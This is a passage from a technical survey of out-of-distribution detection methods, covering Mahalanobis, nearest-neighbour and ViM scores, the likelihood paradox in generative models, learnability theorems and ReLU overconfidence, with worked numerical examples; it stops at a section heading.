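Mahalanobis distance does much worse on near OOD inputs. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 images. The squared distance is a sum with one term per direction in feature space. Only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated the two datasets. The many other directions contributed about equally for ID and OOD images, and their sum outweighed the useful terms.

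Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$R_c(h) = D_c(h) - D_0(h)$$

Suppose two equally common classes have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and each class has a variance of 1 in both directions. The combined data has a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The point (3, 3) matches the second class's mean horizontally but has an unusual vertical value, which carries no information about class. The point (0, 0) lies halfway between the classes. Both points have a squared distance of 9 to the nearest class mean, so the plain score can't separate them. Their squared distances to the combined Gaussian are 9.9 and 0. Subtracting these gives relative distances of −0.9 and 9, so the relative score rates (0, 0) as more unusual.

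Because of this subtraction, a score built for near OOD inputs can miss a far one. In the same example, the point (3, 30) is thirty standard deviations from anything in the training data, but its relative distance is also −0.9 because the two distances grow together.

On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the relative version raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810, but maximum softmax probability reached 0.801. The gains were larger on pretrained networks, which had learned general features from large datasets but had not been fine-tuned for the task. With features from the image-and-caption model CLIP, the AUROC on the same pair rose from 0.714 to 0.818. With features from the language model BERT, the AUROC for detecting user requests outside a fixed list of intents rose from 0.755 to 0.920. Fine-tuning removed most of the advantage. A vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 scored 0.944 with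 the plain distance and 0.931 with the relative one. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that don't help to tell classes apart.

More recent work still treats near OOD inputs as the weak point. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises relative Mahalanobis distance for relying on statistical assumptions that often don't carry over between datasets, and for working less well with many features. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead. In near OOD tests on a small image network, this raised the average AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance from 0.688 to 0.798.

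### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption. Their detector stores the feature vectors of the training images and measures the distance from a new input to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among them. They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. A large distance means few training images resemble the input.

The method depends on first scaling every feature vector to length 1. ID images tend to produce longer vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point the same way. Suppose a training image has features (6, 0), a new ID image has (12, 0) and an OOD image has (3, 3). The OOD image is closer to the training image, at a distance of 4.2 compared with 6 for the ID image. After scaling, the ID image is closer, at a distance of 0 compared with 0.77 for the OOD image. On ImageNet, scaling cut the average FPR95 by 61 percentage points.

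On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 38.0% for energy. However, Mahalanobis distance did much better than nearest-neighbour distance on house numbers (9.2% versus 28.0%) and much worse on photographs of places (83.5% versus 47.8%).

On ImageNet, nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 58.4% for energy, but the whole advantage came from pictures of textures, where the figures were 10.9% and 53.7%. Energy did better on the other three datasets and had the higher average AUROC. The largest improvement came from training the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other classes away. This lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance to 38.5%. Mahalanobis distance on the same network had an FPR95 of 63.2%.

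Storing a random 1% of ImageNet's training images worked almost as well as storing all of them. Sun and colleagues also prove that their rule matches the best possible detector given their density estimate, if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ID features are rare. Near-OOD inputs violate that condition because they cluster close to the training classes.

Nearest-neighbour distance does not use labels, so, like the energy score, it tends to miss inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For example, a photograph that resembles both cats and dogs has many close neighbours and is treated as ID.

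### Combining features with logits

The last layer of a network that turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits discards information, because the features can change in many directions without changing any logit. An unusual image may differ from the training data only in those directions, in which case a logit-based score can't detect it. Feature-based scores that ignore which classes the input resembles can miss differences that would show up in the logits.

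Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, uses both. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, first find the directions in which the training features vary most, typically 512 or 1,000 of them. They split a new input's features into the part that lies along these directions and the remainder, $r$. The length of $r$, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, becomes the logit of an imaginary extra class, "OOD". The constant makes this virtual logit equal, on average over the training images, to the largest real logit. Finally, softmax over the extended list gives a probability for the extra class, and that probability is the score:

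$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}}{\sum_k e^{u_k} + e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}}$$

An input with logits of 4, 1 and 0 and a virtual logit of 2 scores 0.11. Raising only the virtual logit to 6 increases the score to 0.87. Rearranging the formula shows that ViM ranks inputs exactly as $\alpha\lVert r\rVert + E(x)$ would, so it is the energy score with a term added for unfamiliar features.

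The two ingredients have complementary failures. On an ImageNet classifier, Wang and colleagues measured these AUROCs:

| Score | Textures | Animal and plant species | Average of four OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.785 |
| Length of $r$ alone | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.866 |
| ViM | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.909 |

ViM came only third on the species photographs. They had the smallest average remainder of the four datasets, so the added term contributed little.

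The choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of score. On a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than ImageNet, even energy averaged 0.949, Mahalanobis 0.960 and ViM 0.962. On DeiT, a transformer without that pretraining, they averaged 0.728, 0.850 and 0.853. Pretraining on more kinds of object evidently helps, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because the network may have learned from images of the supposedly new classes.

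Results for the same score can also differ greatly between papers. Sun and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.527 for Mahalanobis distance, while Wang and colleagues reported 0.857. Both groups used ImageNet as the training set and the same species dataset as OOD inputs, but their networks differed. Implementation can matter as well. When Wang and colleagues added lower layers to the Mahalanobis score, as Lee and colleagues had recommended, its average AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.56.

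### The likelihood paradox

A seemingly more direct approach uses a generative model of images, which learns the distribution of the inputs, $p(x)$, and assigns any image a likelihood. This likelihood should be high for images like the training data, so a detector could flag images with a low likelihood, an idea that dates back to 1994.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that density-based detection can fail completely, because a model can assign higher likelihoods to images from an unfamiliar dataset than to new images from the dataset it was trained on. They trained Glow, a model that computes an image's likelihood exactly by converting the image into a vector of Gaussian noise through reversible steps. They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, the average number of bits the model would need to encode one pixel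 value, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. After training on CIFAR-10, the model needed 3.464 bits for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.389 for house numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the house numbers needed about 3,300 fewer bits per image. After training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the model needed 2.958 bits for clothing and 1.833 for handwritten digits.

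Models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than the kind of image they were trained on. Two other types of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 did the same: PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one at a time, and a variational autoencoder, which works through a compressed description of the image. Averaging five Glow models barely changed the result. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods, as it should.

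One explanation concerns the architecture together with simple statistics of the pixels. Glow's log-likelihood has two parts, the density of the noise vector and a volume term for how much the reversible steps stretch the space around an image. In the standard model, the volume term produced the high likelihood of house numbers. But the paradox survived in a variant whose volume term is the same for every image. For that variant, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate difference in average log-likelihood between house numbers and CIFAR-10:

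$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big]$$

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds that of the house numbers in each colour channel. The $\alpha$ values depend on the model's learned weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Squares can't be negative, so training can't reverse the sign. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they sit inside the CIFAR-10 distribution, close to its centre. As a check, the researchers moved images' pixels towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihoods. The derivation is a second-order approximation and doesn't cover standard Glow, PixelCNN or the autoencoder.

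Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the effect to the complexity of the image. A house number on a plain wall has large uniform areas in which each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, whatever the model was trained on. This explanation fits the finding that the CIFAR-10 model gave its highest likelihoods to images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The complexity and variance explanations overlap, because an image with less contrast is usually simpler too, and the mid-grey experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

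A third explanation is that high density was never the right criterion. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations away, because the shell contains so much more space. In 3,072 dimensions the distance is about 55 standard deviations, and the density at the centre is $e^{1536}$ times as high as in the shell. The shell is the distribution's typical set, the region where samples have about the average log-likelihood. Pictures of house numbers might have a high density under a model trained on CIFAR-10 and still lie outside its typical set, which would also explain why the model never generates pictures that look like them. Other researchers who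 considered typicality decided that it wasn't a crucial factor.

### Repairing the likelihood

Serrà and colleagues adjust an image's likelihood under a generative model by an estimate of the image's complexity, such as its file size after lossless compression. An image that is likely under the model only because it is simple will also compress well, so the adjustment offsets its high likelihood. They report results comparable to or better than those of existing detectors across many datasets and models.

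Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found the same problem with DNA in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Unclassified bacteria constantly turn up in medical samples, and a classifier should not assign them to a known class. They trained a generative model on DNA sequences from known bacteria, but its likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626 for detecting unknown ones. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of a sequence's letters that were G or C, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria.

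Their solution trains a second model on corrupted copies of the data, in which typically 10 to 20% of the letters or pixel values have been replaced at random. The corruption destroys meaningful patterns but leaves the overall statistics largely intact, so the second model learns mostly background. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\text{full}}(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

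Suppose the full model uses 3.4 bits per dimension to encode a CIFAR-10 image and the background model uses 3.8, while for an image of a house number they use 2.4 and 2.5. The full model uses 0.4 fewer bits than the background model on the CIFAR-10 image but only 0.1 fewer on the house number, so the CIFAR-10 image scores as more in-distribution even though its likelihood under the full model is lower. Relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea to features, with Gaussians in place of the two generative models.

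For models trained on clothing and tested on digits, using the ratio instead of the raw likelihood raised the reported AUROC from 0.089, far worse than guessing, to 0.994. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reprints these figures but says its researchers could not reproduce them with the published code. The method also needs a corruption rate, which Ren and colleagues tuned on OOD datasets other than their test sets. They also describe tuning it on simulated OOD data.

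The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. It takes a batch of $M$ inputs and compares their average negative log-likelihood with the average over the training data, $\hat{H}$:

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right| > \epsilon$$

If the difference exceeds $\epsilon$, the test classifies the batch as OOD. The threshold is set by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out ID data and recording how much their averages vary. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the training images averaged 3.386 bits per dimension. New CIFAR-10 images differed from that by 0.078 and house numbers by 0.997, so a test that ignores the direction of the difference can easily flag the house numbers.

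The test detected OOD data in several of the cases where raw likelihood had failed. It works best on large batches, whose averages are steadier, but a self-driving car has to evaluate each scene as it arrives. The test also misses OOD datasets whose average likelihood matches that of the training data. Results differed drastically between types of generative model on the same pair of datasets, so a good result with one model doesn't carry over to another.

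Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to an image, have the same difficulty with likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects their likelihood estimates through the terms for low levels of noise, which concern fine detail in the pixels. Earlier diffusion-based detectors used how well the model could reconstruct an image after adding noise to it, instead of likelihood. The paper's own score, a likelihood ratio corrected for complexity, performed comparably to the best detectors based on other generative models. The repairs to likelihood therefore extend to diffusion models, which still need them. Nalisnick and colleagues had already suggested that the problem may lie in high-dimensional likelihoods themselves.

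## Proofs and arguments about what these detectors can tell

Most of the detectors described so far take a network trained for another task, usually classification, and use it to judge whether an input is out of distribution. Li and colleagues, at New York University and the bank Capital One, argue that no choice of score can make this reliable. A feature distance measures whether an input produces unusual features, and a softmax score measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to assign. Either can be wrong about whether the input came from another distribution, which is what an engineer wants to know. They don't claim that the task itself is hopeless. Dogs look nothing like trucks, but a network trained only to tell cars from trucks had no reason to learn what makes a dog different.

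### Missing and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simple case by training an image network on only airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. The network classified 95% of new images from these classes correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the feature vectors landed almost entirely among those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Three classes is an extreme case, since a network with more classes has to learn more features.

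For larger networks, Li and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the error no detector could avoid. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and three OOD datasets: textures, photographs of animal and plant species, and ImageNet-OOD, whose pictures belong to classes outside ImageNet's thousand. For each combination they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from feature vectors labelled ID or OOD, labels a real detector never gets. The oracle still made mistakes on held-out images, especially from ImageNet-OOD, and they call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible. That is a little too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better than a linear one, and earlier layers may contain useful information that these features lack.

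Ordinary detectors fell well short of the oracle, partly because most directions in feature space are irrelevant to any given OOD dataset. The researchers recomputed Mahalanobis distance using only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which the pooled ID and OOD features varied most, and kept whichever number worked best. This raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the selection used the OOD images, and it didn't transfer. On one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and species. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to find the useful directions from ID data alone, but on ImageNet-OOD they gave vision transformers little or no improvement.

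### Label uncertainty in the wrong places

Scores based on logits have these problems too, because the logits are computed from the features. These scores also fail in other ways. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and a classifier is reasonably unsure which one to name. These photographs are in-distribution, but logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite failure occurred with striped surfaces, one category in the textures dataset. The networks were about as confident on stripes as on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the scores separated the two no better than chance.

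Li and colleagues then tested 14 networks on all three OOD datasets. The softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the averages for the maximum logit, the energy and the entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) were also above 60%. FPR95 varied widely between networks. The figures below are for the smallest and largest models in the comparison; DINOv2 is a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of web images.

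| Network | Score | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Maximum softmax probability | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Maximum logit | 84.6% | 57.1% |
| DINOv2, largest version | Maximum softmax probability | 56.2% | 48.0% |
| DINOv2, largest version | Maximum logit | 44.8% | 34.4% |

So the claim that most OOD inputs go undetected is more accurate for the small network than for the large one. Still, a detector that accepts a third of texture close-ups as ordinary photographs would be a poor safeguard.

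The same group also tested BART, a language model fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of ID examples. The logit-based scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from image captions as ID, and 83 to 88% of pairs built from questions about Wikipedia. Li and colleagues rightly count these as failures of OOD detection. But the caption dataset involves the same three-way classification, so BART may classify many of those pairs correctly, and flagging correct answers would not be useful.

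On the photographs with several objects, a classifier that splits its probability between two labels is more likely to be marked wrong. The criticism is therefore weaker against using softmax scores to warn of errors than against using them to test where an input came from.

### How far the usual remedies go

A defender can reply that a score designed to measure something else is still useful if it correlates closely enough with whether an input is out of distribution. The argument about mismatched questions doesn't rule this out, so the dispute depends on how well the remedies work, and Li and colleagues tried several.

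Outlier exposure has the best case if only detection matters. It helped a CIFAR-10 classifier on most datasets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very unlike the training outliers. But it lowered accuracy under covariate shift, by over 10% on pictures of the known classes that came from other sources or that the testers had corrupted with noise, blur or fog. Training the network to be unsure about a broad range of images had evidently made it worse at recognising altered pictures of cats and dogs. Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on ID images, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost none. The two groups used different outliers and training procedures, so the loss probably varies with these choices. Losing accuracy matters most in systems that are supposed to keep working when the camera or the weather changes.

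Another remedy adds a class for "anything else". The group trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as belonging to neither known class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. An extra class works if the designer can collect examples similar to the OOD inputs the network will later receive, but for a self-driving car those inputs may be different every time.

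Li and colleagues also reject epistemic uncertainty, which ensembles try to measure, as a way to detect OOD inputs. They argue that with unlimited ID data, a model's parameters would be known exactly and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, although OOD inputs would still exist. In a test with a linear layer on top of fixed features, more ID data did make detection worse. Their argument holds when the ID data can determine the model's parameters. But a deep network may fit the same ID data in many ways that produce different outputs on other inputs, and no number of cat and dog pictures determines how it should respond to an airplane. Disagreement among such networks could persist in principle, though nothing guarantees that an actual ensemble of five will disagree.

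The group is most sympathetic to pretraining on varied data as a remedy. Across 54 networks, higher accuracy on ImageNet generally went with better OOD detection. Part of the gain may be illusory, because the images in ImageNet-OOD come from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and detection improved sharply for networks pretrained on that collection. Even for the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's shortfall on ImageNet-OOD was above 0.05, and the best real detector did worse than the oracle.

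### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that the objection also applies to generative models, even though these estimate the density of the training data directly. ID inputs are numbers drawn from $\mathcal N(0,1)$, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from $\mathcal N(2,1)$. The density model is a bell curve with variance 1 and an adjustable mean $\mu$, and it is most accurate when $\mu=0$.

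A detector based on this model's density flags numbers far from $\mu$. With $\mu=0$, it treats 2 and −2 as equally suspicious. But the ratio of the two true densities is

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})} = e^{2x-2}$$

The ratio of OOD to ID density is about 7.4 at $x=2$ and about 1/400 at $x=-2$. Flagging −2 is therefore a mistake, because it is rare among ID inputs but much rarer among OOD inputs. Moving $\mu$ to the left improves the detector by making it score −2 as less suspicious.

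The improvement is easy to calculate. An OOD number $y$ lies farther from $\mu$ than an ID number $x$ does exactly when $(y-x)(y+x-2\mu)$ is positive. The two factors are independent and normally distributed, so with $\Phi$ as the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve,

$$\text{AUROC}(\mu) = \Phi(\sqrt2)\,\Phi\big(\sqrt2(1-\mu)\big) + \big[1-\Phi(\sqrt2)\big]\big[1-\Phi\big(\sqrt2(1-\mu)\big)\big]$$

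The middle column below gives the results. The last column repeats the calculation for OOD inputs on the other side, from $\mathcal N(-2,1)$.

| Mean of the model | AUROC, OOD around 2 | AUROC, OOD around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the accurate model | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Far below zero | Approaches 0.921 | Approaches 0.079 |

The best detector for OOD inputs around 2 is therefore a very poor model of the ID data. But its advantage depends on choosing it with the side of the OOD inputs in mind. If they are around −2 instead, a model with mean −1 does no better than guessing, while the accurate model does as well as before. Someone who doesn't know which side the OOD inputs will be on has good reason to keep the accurate model. The example shows that ID data alone can't determine the best detector. Flagging low densities needs an extra assumption to justify it, such as the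 even spread of OOD inputs in Sun and colleagues' proof about nearest neighbours.

Li and colleagues found something similar with real features. They fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class, as the Mahalanobis distance method does, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions alike. This worsened the fit to ID data but steadily improved detection of ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet was reasonably good at flagging unfamiliar species but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately after noise was added, even though it had never trained on them.

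Density also depends on how finely a model divides its subject into categories. In another of the paper's examples, the training data contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed may rate any dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat, which is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals. Testing for typicality doesn't solve this problem, because someone must still choose what to measure. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, the point at the centre is extremely atypical if you measure its distance from the origin, but perfectly typical if you measure the average of its coordinates.

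### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked a broader question about every possible algorithm, whether or not it reads a classifier's outputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results. An algorithm receives labelled ID examples and no OOD examples, and picks a detector from some family, such as all networks of a given size. The task is learnable if the chosen detector gets as close as desired to the best one in the family as the number of examples grows. The algorithm must achieve this for every allowed pair of ID and OOD distributions, with the same guarantee for all pairs on how fast the error shrinks.

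If every pair of distributions is allowed, the task is not learnable for any family that offers a real choice between accepting and flagging. The trouble comes from overlap, when some inputs can come from either distribution. Let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ be the average losses of detector $h$ on ID and OOD inputs, and let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs that are OOD. Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires

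$$\min_h \big[(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\alpha)\min_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\min_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

(Strictly, the minima are greatest lower bounds.) In words, one detector must do as well on the mixture as two separate detectors could, each handling only one kind of input. Suppose both distributions consist of the same single photograph, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1. A detector that always accepts makes no ID errors, and one that always flags makes no OOD errors, so the right-hand side is zero. But any single decision about the photograph is wrong on a share $\alpha$ or $1-\alpha$ of the inputs, so if half the inputs are OOD, the left-hand side is 0.5. The better decision depends on $\alpha$, and ID examples give no information about $\alpha$.

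Even when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, the task remains unlearnable if the family of detectors can flag any given input, can accept unlimited numbers of inputs, and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family can divide into two groups in every possible way, and networks of a fixed size generally have a finite one. Roughly, ID and OOD inputs can then be interleaved in patterns too intricate for any detector in the family to separate. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible.

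Positive results need further restrictions. For standard fully connected networks and distributions that don't overlap, Fang and colleagues find the task learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images are finite in number, but a small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels can take $256^{3072}$ forms. With finitely many inputs and one ID class, an algorithm could succeed by memorising its training examples and flagging everything else. The guarantee would then be useful only once the algorithm had seen nearly every ID image it was likely to meet.

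A more useful result applies when there are only finitely many possible ID distributions, as when a designer works with a few fixed datasets, and the inputs are bounded. The task is then learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution, the family must contain a detector that is nearly the best both on the ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that may accompany them. Fang and colleagues take this to support detection of far OOD images, whose content and style differ clearly from the training data. They also conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

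Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard in which the amount of data needed may vary from problem to problem. This corrects the most pessimistic reading of the theorems, but the weaker standard is less useful for safety work because an engineer may not know in advance how many examples are enough.

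These results don't refute Li and colleagues' criticism of existing detectors, because a proof that some algorithm can learn the task doesn't show that thresholding a classifier's logits is such an algorithm. But the theorems also limit the alternatives that Li and colleagues recommend, which estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That probability depends on what the OOD inputs are like and how common they are, and any such method has to get this information from sample outliers or from an assumption.

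### Confidence far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large group of neural network classifiers give confident predictions in regions they have learned nothing about, where one might expect low confidence. These networks use the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

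Once it is fixed which activations are zero, every remaining step in such a network is linear or adds a constant. There are finitely many patterns of zeros, so the input space divides into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within region $l$, the logits are $V^l x + a^l$, where the matrix $V^l$ and vector $a^l$ are fixed. Suppose that no $V^l$ has two identical rows, which means that no two logits change in exactly the same way throughout a region. Then for almost every input $x$,

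$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\ \max_k\ p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

Multiplying $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outward along a straight line from the origin. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the line can't keep switching between them, so it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a growing margin, so its softmax probability approaches 1. For example, if the logits along one line are $0.2\alpha+1$ for "cat" and $0.1\alpha+2$ for "dog", they are equal at $\alpha=10$ and each class gets a probability of 0.5. At $\alpha=50$ the probability of "cat" is 0.982, and at $\alpha=100$ it is 0.9999.

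A high softmax temperature only delays this, because a margin that grows without limit still does so after being divided by 1,000. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) adds support with a related proof that very wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach linear functions along every direction from the origin.

Hein and colleagues' theorem covers only softmax confidence, though they state more broadly that no technique operating on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. But if all the logits fall as the input moves along a line, and one falls more slowly than the rest, its softmax probability approaches 1 while the maximum logit falls, so an energy detector would flag the input. Feature distances usually grow along such a line too, but Sun and colleagues discard that growth by scaling every feature vector to length 1.

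Real images can't move outward forever, because each pixel has a minimum and maximum value. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. To test how much this matters, they multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10, which put most of the inputs outside the valid range. After they moved the scaled images back into that range, each of four ordinary classifiers still gave at least 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%. The experiment shows that classifiers can also be highly confident about nonsense images with valid pixels, but it tested only one way of constructing them.

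Training can reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, searched around each one for the version on which the network was most confident, and penalised that confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence on images of house numbers fell from 0.800 to 0.263 and the AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.981. The error rate on ID images hardly changed, at 8.87% before and 8.44% after, so this kind of training need not reduce ID accuracy. But with CIFAR-100 images as OOD inputs, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.852. Training on noise does little to help a network detect unfamiliar photographs that resemble its training images. The theorem also still holds for the retrained network, which reaches high confidence farther from the training data.

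This behaviour comes from the architecture. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes less to the logits the farther it is from the input. Hein and colleagues prove that far from all the examples, the network's logits become nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. The ReLU theorem doesn't cover language models either, because their attention layers aren't piecewise linear and a prompt made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary can't be multiplied by 100.

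### Drift towards a constant prediction

In experiments with realistic inputs, networks are often less confident away from their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became more unusual, predictions tended to drift towards one fixed output. This was usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best prediction a network can make without using the input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the frequency of each label in the training data. If cats, dogs and horses are equally common, the constant solution gives each a probability of one third.

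The group used eight datasets, mostly of images. To measure how unusual a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell the two apart, and 1 meant it always could. They also measured how far each prediction was from the constant solution and compared the average distance for each set with its score. For several kinds of network and loss function, predictions were closer on average to the constant solution when the score was higher.

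In their explanation, the weights in a trained layer respond strongly to a limited set of directions, and the features of ordinary inputs lie mostly along them. Unusual inputs produce features that fit those directions less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The output then comes mainly from the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of input. In the networks they examined, the accumulated biases came close to the constant solution. This would explain why softmax scores detect OOD inputs as well as they do, even though the scores measure label uncertainty. It also suggests that the dogs in Li and colleagues' test were missed because their features fitted the directions that the network had learned for cats.

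Kang and colleagues support this mechanism with a theorem about a simplified case: deep ReLU networks without biases, two labels, inputs of length at most 1, and training by infinitely small steps. In sufficiently deep and wide networks of this kind, each layer ends up responding almost entirely to a single direction. If the features of OOD inputs have only a small component along that direction in any one layer, the final output is small. The researchers expect OOD features to meet this condition because nothing in training aligns them with that direction, but they don't prove it.

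The two theorems can hold for the same network. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output. An unusual input of length 1 may give an output of only 0.01, which means nearly equal probabilities for two labels, but the same input multiplied by 1,000 gives an output of 10 and near certainty. Hein and colleagues describe inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues describe unusual inputs of ordinary size. Most natural images are of ordinary size, so the drift is the more relevant result for cameras, provided that it occurs.

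Predictions don't always drift toward the constant when inputs are unusual. Images that Kang and colleagues deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger features than ordinary digits, and predictions farther from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted toward the constant when the pictures were blurred, but moved away from it, toward higher ages, when speckled noise was added. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unusual input can therefore contain a pattern that resembles a feature the network relies on, making its output more extreme.

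The experiments also covered only shifts in which the right label was still one of the known ones, such as sketches of familiar objects or new subtypes of a familiar class, so they don't show how often pictures of entirely new classes cause the same drift. For the only text dataset, which consisted of Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only the OOD reviews that the network had misclassified, to strengthen the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident on their errors anyway, so this result can't separate the effect of an unusual input from that of a hard one.

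The constant prediction can also be confident. If 99% of a hospital's training scans are healthy, a standard classifier's best constant prediction is "healthy" with a probability of 0.99. A strange scan that pushed the network towards that prediction would be confidently labelled healthy. Kang and colleagues show how a designer can choose a safer default. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 point for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$ points on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. In tests on four datasets, these networks abstained more often as the shift grew, while standard classifiers almost never abstained. The reward-predicting networks also earned more points, by a margin that widened with the shift.

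## Benchmark tests on image classifiers

Researchers test detectors for image classifiers in two ways. In a separation test, they mix a classifier's ordinary test images with images from other datasets and measure how well the detector separates the two. In an error test, they measure how well the detector flags the images that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers can use the same detector scores for both tests, because only the labels differ. But the best detector in one test is often not the best in the other, so an engineer who checks only one test may pick the wrong detector.

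### Telling datasets apart

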